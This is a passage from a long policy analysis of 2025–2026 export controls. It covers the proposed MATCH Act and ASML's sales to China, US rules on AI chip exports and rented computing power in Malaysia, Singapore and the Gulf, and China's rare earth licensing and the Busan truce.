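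FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this the "allied gap". Maggie Goodlander, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, described the goal as a level playing field in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a statement from the lead sponsor's office. John Moolenaar, another sponsor, argued that Chinese companies will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out of the market.

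The term "free-riding" fits deposition and etching better than it fits lithography. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research, so its sales can replace theirs. ASML has no American rival in immersion lithography, so its scanner sales take no business from American companies. They may even help those companies, since a factory with more scanners needs more of the other tools. The argument against ASML's sales is about security, because Chinese factories could not make advanced chips in quantity without its machines.

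Under the bill, allied companies would bear much of the cost of that security. The bill requires officials to tell Congress what incentives might persuade allies to join, but it includes no compensation for them. France, a nuclear exporter, was also reluctant to join the other nuclear suppliers, and Washington persuaded it by accepting milder rules.

### The European and Chinese objections

The Dutch government told POLITICO in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It objects less to restricting China than to losing the power to decide for itself. It has controlled exports of ASML's best machines since 2019, and prefers case-by-case licensing to a blanket ban. Germany, whose companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML, backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, along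 with France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden. Zeiss warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European companies. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*).

Global Times reports that if the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the rest of the EU. The EU could add the law to its blocking statute, a step similar to the British orders of 1982. But the turbine makers already had many of the American parts they needed, while ASML needs new light sources, components and software from the United States every month. Losing them would stop most of its production, and giving up a tenth of its revenue would be a much smaller loss. The statute did not keep European companies in Iran,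 and ASML depends on American supplies more directly than most of them did.

But Washington also needs ASML. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to keep serving China, the United States could punish the company severely only by hurting its own chipmakers. Fines and limits on the few parts used only in DUV machines are more credible threats. The Dutch government could also invoke the Sensor judgment, but it should not count on the protective principle failing again, because the United States can link advanced chips to weapons more directly than it could link a gas pipeline to them.

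ASML might also have to break one country's law to obey another's. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties, according to IO+. China's commerce ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the bill became law. China could limit exports of critical raw materials on which European manufacturers depend, including rare earths. Like the Dutch, China objects to extraterritorial rules, but it also opposes any denial of the machines, even one that all the suppliers freely agreed to.

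American opponents who want to keep the president free to bargain raise a different objection. Amuse on X argues that, under the bill, Jetten would know in advance which offers Trump could legally accept. But limiting what Trump can accept could also make the threat more credible. After Trump's 2025 bargain with China over export rules, an ally might reasonably expect to bargain its way out of this law too, and a deadline written into law would make waiting a worse strategy.

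### Selling the chips while banning the machines

Sjoerdsma has also asked why the Netherlands should stop selling machines while the United States still allows some AI chips to go to China. "That doesn't add up," he told the Dutch parliament. European governments made much the same complaint about American grain in 1982.

American policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. After the United States limited these sales in October 2022, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made weaker versions for China that stayed within the limits, and the United States tightened them a year later. In 2025 Trump's second administration blocked Nvidia's main remaining chip for China and then allowed it again. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds.

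Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the same defence package, would ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. H200 sales could still resume case by case.

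Treating chips and machines differently can be consistent. A Chinese company that buys chips gets a fixed number that will be outdated in a few years, while a factory that buys a scanner can make chips for decades. Selling chips may also take customers away from Huawei. But Chinese companies can use the H200 to train AI models immediately, without the low yields and delays of Chinese production. Taking a share of the revenue also makes it harder to persuade the Dutch that the controls are only about security, especially as nobody has offered ASML a similar deal.

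### What Chinese factories can do

The ban on EUV machines has held. ASML has never shipped one to China, so Chinese factories use DUV machines, which cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure. Instead, the factories divide the pattern for a layer into parts and expose the wafer several times, which takes longer and introduces more errors. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors this way.

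Industry insiders put SMIC's yield of usable chips at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times. SMIC thus needs two wafers, and about twice the machine time, to make as many good chips as a competitor gets from one wafer, even before the extra exposures. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. The controls have therefore made advanced Chinese chips expensive and scarce but not stopped production.

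China exported $256.75 billion worth of chips in the first eight months of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. But the average value per chip rose by 95.8 per cent, so the number exported grew by only about 4 per cent. Much of the increase in value probably reflects the worldwide shortage of memory chips. The export figures also leave out most of China's AI processors, because Chinese companies use them at home. China's main strength is in older chips, and it makes about two-thirds of the world's supply at 28 nanometres, a standard size for cars and household electronics. A ban on all immersion machines would limit growth in older chips too, and raise prices for foreign buyers.

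China has prepared for such a ban. By one estimate, it has 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stored enough of them for three years of expansion. A ban on new machines would therefore have little effect on those two companies for more than half of the MATCH Act's five years. But without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. Negotiators in Congress thus weakened the part of the bill that could work fastest when they replaced the servicing ban with a licence requirement.

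They may have had good reason to. A lithography expert who writes as Lithos Graphein predicts that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, many would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. The company could hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and study their data. Licensed servicing keeps the factories dependent on ASML, and Washington could still refuse the licences later.

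ASML's managers argue more broadly that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and China was already funding substitutes before 2022. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's market for chipmaking tools rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, even though ASML had record sales there during that period. Continued access to foreign machines did not stop substitution, although it may have slowed it in lithography, where Chinese factories could still buy better ones from abroad.

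Lithography remains the weakest part of China's toolmaking industry. The main Chinese producer, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, has developed an immersion machine, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any factory uses it in production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

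## AI chips: the terms set for third countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. Smugglers also moved chips into China through neighbouring countries. American controls on China therefore depend on what dozens of other governments allow. Most of their countries neither make advanced chips nor face a ban on buying them. Since January 2025 the United States has asked these governments for security guarantees, investment, customer records and, at times, looser ties with Beijing.

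The United States has mostly set these terms alone. Nvidia designs the leading chips in California, and the foreign direct product rule lets the US government claim jurisdiction over almost all the others.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required an American licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement according to where the buyer and its parent company were based.

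Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes three tiers of countries. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. The remaining 120 or so countries were in the middle tier and faced quotas.

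The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

A company in a middle-tier country could buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Beyond that it needed a licence, which officials would normally grant until the country reached its quota of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

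Companies that wanted more chips had to apply for trusted status. An American cloud company with that status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the top tier and 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country, such as India. A company from the middle tier needed separate approval for each country it built in, and had to pass checks on its owners, staff, suppliers and physical security. Its quota would keep its clusters about a year behind those needed to train the most advanced models.

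The tiers offended countries that considered themselves close partners. The rule put India and Israel in the middle tier, and placed 10 European Union members in the top tier and 17 below it. Hmaidi and Chang pointed out in *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress* that a cloud company serving Austria might therefore build its data centre in Germany. Carnegie also found that a buyer could exploit the rule by setting up several shell companies and claiming 1,700 chips for each.

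Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Kirkland, *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. American companies had also pressed for easier access to foreign markets. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

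Hmaidi and Chang had predicted that other countries would have to follow American rules until China or someone else could supply high-end chips. The Diffusion Rule never took effect, so it didn't test this prediction. Even if it had taken effect, most countries' compliance would have been weak evidence of American leverage, because few of them wanted close to 50,000 H100s. India and the Gulf states did, and Washington made its largest bargains in the Gulf.

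### What the Gulf states gave for their chips

The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf in 2023, partly because it feared they would end up in China. The company most affected was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese companies. Over the following months, G42 sold those investments and agreed to remove the equipment. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments.

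President Trump began a tour of the Gulf on 13 May 2025, the day his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. He and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

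Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain that November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised a pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on strict security and reporting conditions. A GB300 is several times as powerful as an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded what the Diffusion Rule had allowed an entire middle-tier country over three years.

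G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is the best evidence that the chips gave Washington leverage, because the company had chosen those suppliers and dropped them only after it needed American licences. The investment pledges are weaker evidence, because Gulf funds were already investing heavily in the United States and a trillion-dollar pledge with no fixed schedule is hard to check. The pledges also make the controls look partly commercial, as the American launch terms did by protecting Intelsat.

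Carnegie had warned against relying on such bargains, arguing that American officials could not properly negotiate dozens of them and might trade away a strategic technology for minor concessions. The UAE's terms have since improved. In July 2026 the United States reclassified the country, so officials now approve its licence applications by default, and companies on an approved list need no licence for most purchases, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

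### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide mainly because it is hard to see where chips go after they leave the factory.

The most prominent current case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across South-east Asia. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted some of them to China. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its list of restricted buyers on 23 November 2026. These were the first additions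 since October 2025. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls, and Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that investigators have not established that it diverted chips.

Renting chips was easier because it was legal. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that this requirement outlasted the Diffusion Rule (BIS 2026). But the company could use chips that someone else owned. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, engineers from one Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, built AI models in data centres there and planned to take the models home.

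Malaysian law did not require data centres to reveal their customers. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia limited its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

That limit may have had a legal purpose. BIS now says that its older licence requirement always covered chips for a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has told companies to report themselves if they had read the requirement more narrowly.

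### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule directly restricts the renting of computing power. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs an American licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered there, even if the customer itself is not.

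The threshold of 12 million in processing performance equals about 760 H100s, each rated at 15,800. With their servers and cooling, these chips draw roughly one megawatt, a tiny fraction of the Malaysian capacity thought to serve Chinese customers, though much of that capacity doesn't use advanced chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same processing performance as the H100, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also reach it.

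Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 4,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology company. The rented chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. If the data centre moves half of the rented chips to a second site but runs the two sites as one system, officials count the chips at both sites together. If it instead rents the chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for the Chinese company, the rule still applies. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, which may help Chinese shopping and social media companies.

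The chip seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese use. A data centre that keeps its customers secret will therefore struggle to buy more chips, whoever those customers are. In the earlier comparison, this requirement raises p, the probability that the coalition detects cheating.

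The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that was providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. For chips sold without a licence from now on, the seller must tell the buyer that switching to a restricted use later will need American permission, according to the National Law Review. The buyer of a new chip therefore accepts a condition of supply, much like the buyer of a German tank, but the owner of an older chip may never have agreed to one.

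The US government can't switch off a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state where many of the data centres are. Apart from legal penalties, its main threat is to refuse the owner the next generation of chips, which matters to any data centre that must replace its chips every few years to stay competitive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies for a licence and is still waiting when the 90 days end.

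Another part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. American-owned buyers are exempt if the transactions are reported every month. Officials will consider each application individually. They will weigh, among other things, how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, so a Thai company's chances depend partly on what the Thai government does.

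Commerce can add more countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. It may have to if, as Carnegie predicted in 2025, controls on South-east Asia push smuggling to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Under the rule, Commerce will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Import restrictions would give the US leverage through access to its market as well as to chips, which might matter to a country that needs few chips but wants to sell clothes or furniture to Americans.

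The November rule is less strict toward third countries than the Diffusion Rule was. It sets no quotas, does not limit the size of the cluster a Malaysian or Brazilian company may build for itself, and drops the earlier controls on exporting the most powerful closed models. Its conditions concern who may use the chips and do not require a third country to make its own AI systems safe.

### Malaysia's compliance

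Malaysia had started tightening its controls well before this. In July 2025, while American officials were reportedly drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, it began requiring a permit for advanced American chips leaving the country. The requirement did not restrict renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia. Such rentals brought the country investment and were also legal under American rules.

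That October, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it agreed to align itself with American export controls and to stop its companies from making sales that those controls had blocked others from making. In return, the United States exempted a long list of products from the 19 per cent tariff it kept on most Malaysian goods. In February 2026, before the agreement had entered into force, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then called the agreement null and void. Its legal status is unclear, but Malaysia has lost much of its reason to honour it, because the tariffs it was meant to soften no longer have a legal basis.

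Malaysia promised to follow the November rule anyway. Johari said on 18 November that data centres should comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV, "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

Malaysia's government changed its treatment of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, within two weeks. On 10 November Johari said the company was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had formally requested an investigation. On 13 November his ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company. Malaysia had no treaty duty to enforce the American blacklist. Even so, after the blacklisting it arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host,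 lease space to or serve any of the seven listed companies, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

The cost seems bearable for Malaysia as a whole. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the restrictions would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia had much more to lose by refusing. Data centre and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, about $30 billion, and many of them need American chips.

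Malaysia's promises are better evidence of leverage than India's acceptance of the Russian oil price cap, which saved India money, but Malaysia has not yet carried out most of them. In late November the trade ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The ministry plans to make operators disclose their controlled chips, and the government expects to introduce a data centre bill in parliament in 2027, probably after the February deadline. Many operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers. Some provide only the building and power, and may not know who is using the computers inside.

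### Singapore and the question of equal treatment

Singapore was more guarded and did not endorse the new rule. Its government said that it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Officials said they were studying the rule and talking to Washington about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies (The Straits Times, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

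Singapore had begun its own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025, over suspected false declarations about computer servers. Such declarations are an offence under Singaporean law, so the investigation reflects a shared interest more than American pressure. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said that Singapore learned of BIS's interest in Megaspeed only around June 2025. Washington was asking third countries to detect diversion, but according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, it gave Singapore very little help when Singapore later asked for assistance in getting information from Supermicro, the American server maker.

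The exemption for American companies also causes resentment. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, needs a licence to buy chips for a computing service that it says serves only Singapore, mostly public agencies and researchers, while an American-owned competitor in the same building does not need one. Singtel expects little effect and says it will get the licences it needs (The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*). The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier for the US government to supervise, but it gives them a commercial advantage.

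The UAE, by contrast, kept the favourable terms it had negotiated, though its data centres still need permission to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Other governments can see that the UAE promised large investments in the United States and then received better treatment than Singapore, and they might reasonably conclude that promising investment helps more than having a clean record.

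### Pax Silica and the letter telling partners to choose

The United States has also tried to build a broader group around its technology. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI systems and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is not binding. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories after a June 2026 summit, when the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and six others joined. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

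Members get access to shared investment projects and what the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* calls "concierge" help with buying American AI products. They do not get a right to chips. Singapore is a member but is still one of the five countries that need licences. Israel is also a member, but Holland & Knight expects the November rule to disrupt Israeli chip designers immediately unless BIS has already approved them. The declaration also places few demands on members. The Netherlands and Germany signed it in June but were opposing the MATCH Act in November.

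In July 2026 China's President Xi Jinping launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, is the only country known to have joined both groups.

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling partners that they could not belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. The draft did not mention China by name. The version reported by the Taipei Times included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of a looser American statement on AI from June, a figure that appears to include the United States.

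The State Department had not sent the letter when Reuters reported on it, and would not discuss it. It is unclear whether the department has sent it since. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* suggested watching how Kazakhstan responds, since its minerals give it some leverage.

Exclusion from Pax Silica would be a mild punishment by itself. An excluded country would lose introductions, some investment opportunities and a chance at grants, the first of which range from $1 million to $50 million. The threat would be much stronger if Washington linked membership to chip licences. It could probably do so without a new law, because officials already consider foreign policy when they review licence applications. But the link would also give countries in both groups a stronger reason to look for chips elsewhere.

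### Do Chinese open-weight models offer a way out?

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them without permission from Washington or Beijing. The head of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, said in August 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads. On this view, a country that dislikes American terms can use Chinese models instead.

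A government can download a Chinese model instead of using an American one. It then doesn't have to pay an American company for access or worry that Washington will cut it off. It also doesn't have to train a large model itself, which takes far more chips than running one on a small scale. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine are enough to hold the model. A ministry or a university could run it on a few dozen.

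Serving an AI model to millions of people takes thousands of chips, and free models make those chips more valuable. If a good model costs nothing to download, a company with a data centre can sell more services and will want more hardware. Free models therefore weaken the leverage of American AI companies but may strengthen that of whoever controls the chips.

To escape that leverage, a country would need Chinese chips too. The Commerce Department tried to discourage this on the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. Within a week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use about 3,000 Huawei processors and run DeepSeek's models. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. Even without American pressure, Huawei would have had trouble supplying many such projects,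 because Chinese factories can't yet make enough advanced chips for customers at home.

The supply of Chinese models is not guaranteed either. The analyst Rui Ma argued that the draft letter might backfire by making the United States look like the side that restricts access while China offers open technology. But that summer Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models. Beijing cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a country could keep using today's models but might have to look elsewhere for their successors.

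## China's rare earth controls: leverage in the other direction

China is short of advanced chips, but it makes more than 90% of the strongest magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025 its government began to require licences for exporting many of them. Seven months later, without needing any partners, China got the United States to suspend one of its own export controls as part of a bargain over rare earths, the metals in those magnets.

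### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. The International Energy Agency calculates that magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare earth consumption by value. The main rare earths in these magnets are neodymium and praseodymium, and small amounts of dysprosium and terbium help the magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot.

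In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of sintered permanent magnets, the type used in most high-performance motors. In 2005 it made about half of those magnets. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia cut its share of refining to 85 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

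Ore is the easiest part of the supply chain to replace, although a new mine takes about eight years on average. Rare earth elements are so alike chemically that separating them is slow and exacting, and few companies outside China make the equipment to do it. The ore also often contains uranium and thorium, which leave radioactive waste that few countries can handle. A country that opens a mine may therefore still have to send its ore to China.

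Buyers spend little on rare earths compared with what they lose without them. The metals make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value, so a carmaker may be unable to finish a €30,000 car because it lacks less than €300 worth of material.

### The April licences

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets that contain some of them. The commerce ministry's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (MOFCOM, 2025) took effect the day it appeared and covered exports to every country.

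Delays in granting licences were enough to stop factories, even though China had not banned exports. CLEPA's *Urgent action needed* (2025), a statement from Europe's car parts makers, said in early June that companies had filed hundreds of applications and that Chinese officials seemed to have approved about a quarter. Some applicants had to reveal sensitive technical information. Several European plants and production lines shut down. Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan, and Ford idled the factory that builds its Explorer. "It's hand-to-mouth right now," Ford's chief executive said in Bloomberg's *Ford CEO Says Rare Earth Supply Is ‘Day to Day’* (2025).

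Supplies recovered as officials issued more licences. China exported 3,188 tonnes of magnets in June, nearly half of them to the European Union (Li, 2025, *EU share of China's rare earth magnet shipments jumps in June*). That was only about two-thirds of the monthly average for 2024. American carmakers got a simplified licensing process for six months, according to S&P Global (2025). Even after trade picked up, some rare earths cost up to six times as much in Europe as in China (IEA, 2025, *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality*).

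### The October rules and their American model

The United States began the next round on 29 September 2025, when the Commerce Department announced the Affiliates Rule. The US list of restricted buyers names companies individually, so a listed company could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies.

China answered ten days later with much wider controls. It added five elements, including holmium, which magnet makers had started using in place of those it had restricted in April. It also restricted the equipment and technology for refining rare earths. Both steps held down S, the value of the buyer's best substitute in the earlier comparison, much as the MATCH Act would by keeping foreign components from Chinese toolmakers.

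The most ambitious part of the controls applied to goods made outside China. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnet materials, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. Suppose a German factory builds an €800 motor around a magnet containing €1 of Chinese dysprosium. The share is 0.125 per cent, so the factory would need Beijing's permission to sell the motor to a robot maker in Ohio. It would also have to give the robot maker a written declaration of the Chinese content, and the robot maker would have to do the same for its own buyers if its product still met the threshold.

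The law firm Jones Day (2025) describes these provisions as Chinese versions of American rules. The 0.1 per cent test corresponded to the American threshold for controlled parts in foreign goods, which is usually 25 per cent for goods going to China. Another provision covered goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare earth technology, just as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology. A third copied the 50 per cent ownership test that Washington had just announced.

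The Chinese rule covered exports to anywhere outside China, while the strictest American versions apply only to goods going to particular countries, factories or companies. But it applied only to a list of magnets, related materials and parts containing them, whereas the American rule for listed companies can cover almost anything with a chip in it. Chinese officials would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users. They would decide case by case on goods for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses, so they could have put pressure on the same industry that the American controls protect.

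China suspended the provisions on foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December 2025. So nobody knows whether German motor makers would have obeyed them, or how Chinese officials would have traced a euro's worth of dysprosium through several factories.

### The Busan bargain

Trump threatened China with an additional 100 per cent tariff the day after the October announcement. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed on a truce. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) presented the concessions in pairs. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China would suspend its October controls for the same period. Each side would also cut or suspend tariffs and suspend its port measures against the other's shipping.

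The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) claimed much more, saying that China would issue general licences for American users of rare earths and several other minerals. It called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But China did not withdraw the April licensing requirement. It separately suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons.

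In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the Busan deal by two months, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). In early December the main export controls stood as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider Chinese controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
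| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters need licences |
| Chinese ban on dual-use goods for the US military (December 2024) | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce has not restored normal trade. American rare earth imports were still nearly 75 per cent below their level before the restrictions, according to an analysis by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). Chinese customs figures in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) show a smaller drop, with magnet shipments to the United States in August 13 per cent lower than a year before. But these figures cover only magnets, and the comparison is with August 2025,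 when the licences were already in force.

*美, 中에 "부산 무역합의 즉각 이행" 촉구* (이, 2026), a Korean report citing the Financial Times, says American officials estimate that China has fulfilled about two-thirds of its rare earth commitments, while China denies falling short. The agreement set no quantities, so neither side can prove its case. China can also slow its licensing without formally breaking the deal.

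### What the controls won

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is China's clearest gain. MNI, a financial news service, says in *US-CHINA* that this was a key Chinese aim at Busan, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) also describes it as an exchange for the rare earth suspension. But the rule was only a month old, and the controls China suspended in return were newer still. The bargain returned both sides roughly to where they had been in early September, except that the United States had learned how damaging China's response to another restriction might be.

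The tariff cuts are harder to attribute to the rare earth controls. Washington took 10 percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, and in return China promised to act against the chemicals used to make the drug. China also suspended most of its retaliatory tariffs and agreed to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025. China had nearly stopped buying them that year, which gave it separate leverage over a president with many supporters in farming states. The US Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs later removed the legal basis for the fentanyl tariffs.

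China did not get the United States to repeal its 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking tools. Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 is weak evidence of a concession, because he asked for a share of the revenue in return and had other reasons to want the sales. The American blacklist is better evidence of restraint. The Commerce Department added no companies to it for more than a year, until the Megaspeed case.

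That restraint had limits, since the November rule on rented chips came while the truce was still in force. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry said the new restrictions violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But five days after the rule took effect, the ministry extended the pause on the gallium ban. Xi has reasons to keep relations calm, including a Communist Party congress in 2027, though China could still retaliate if the United States enforces the rule strictly.

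### Japan after 2010

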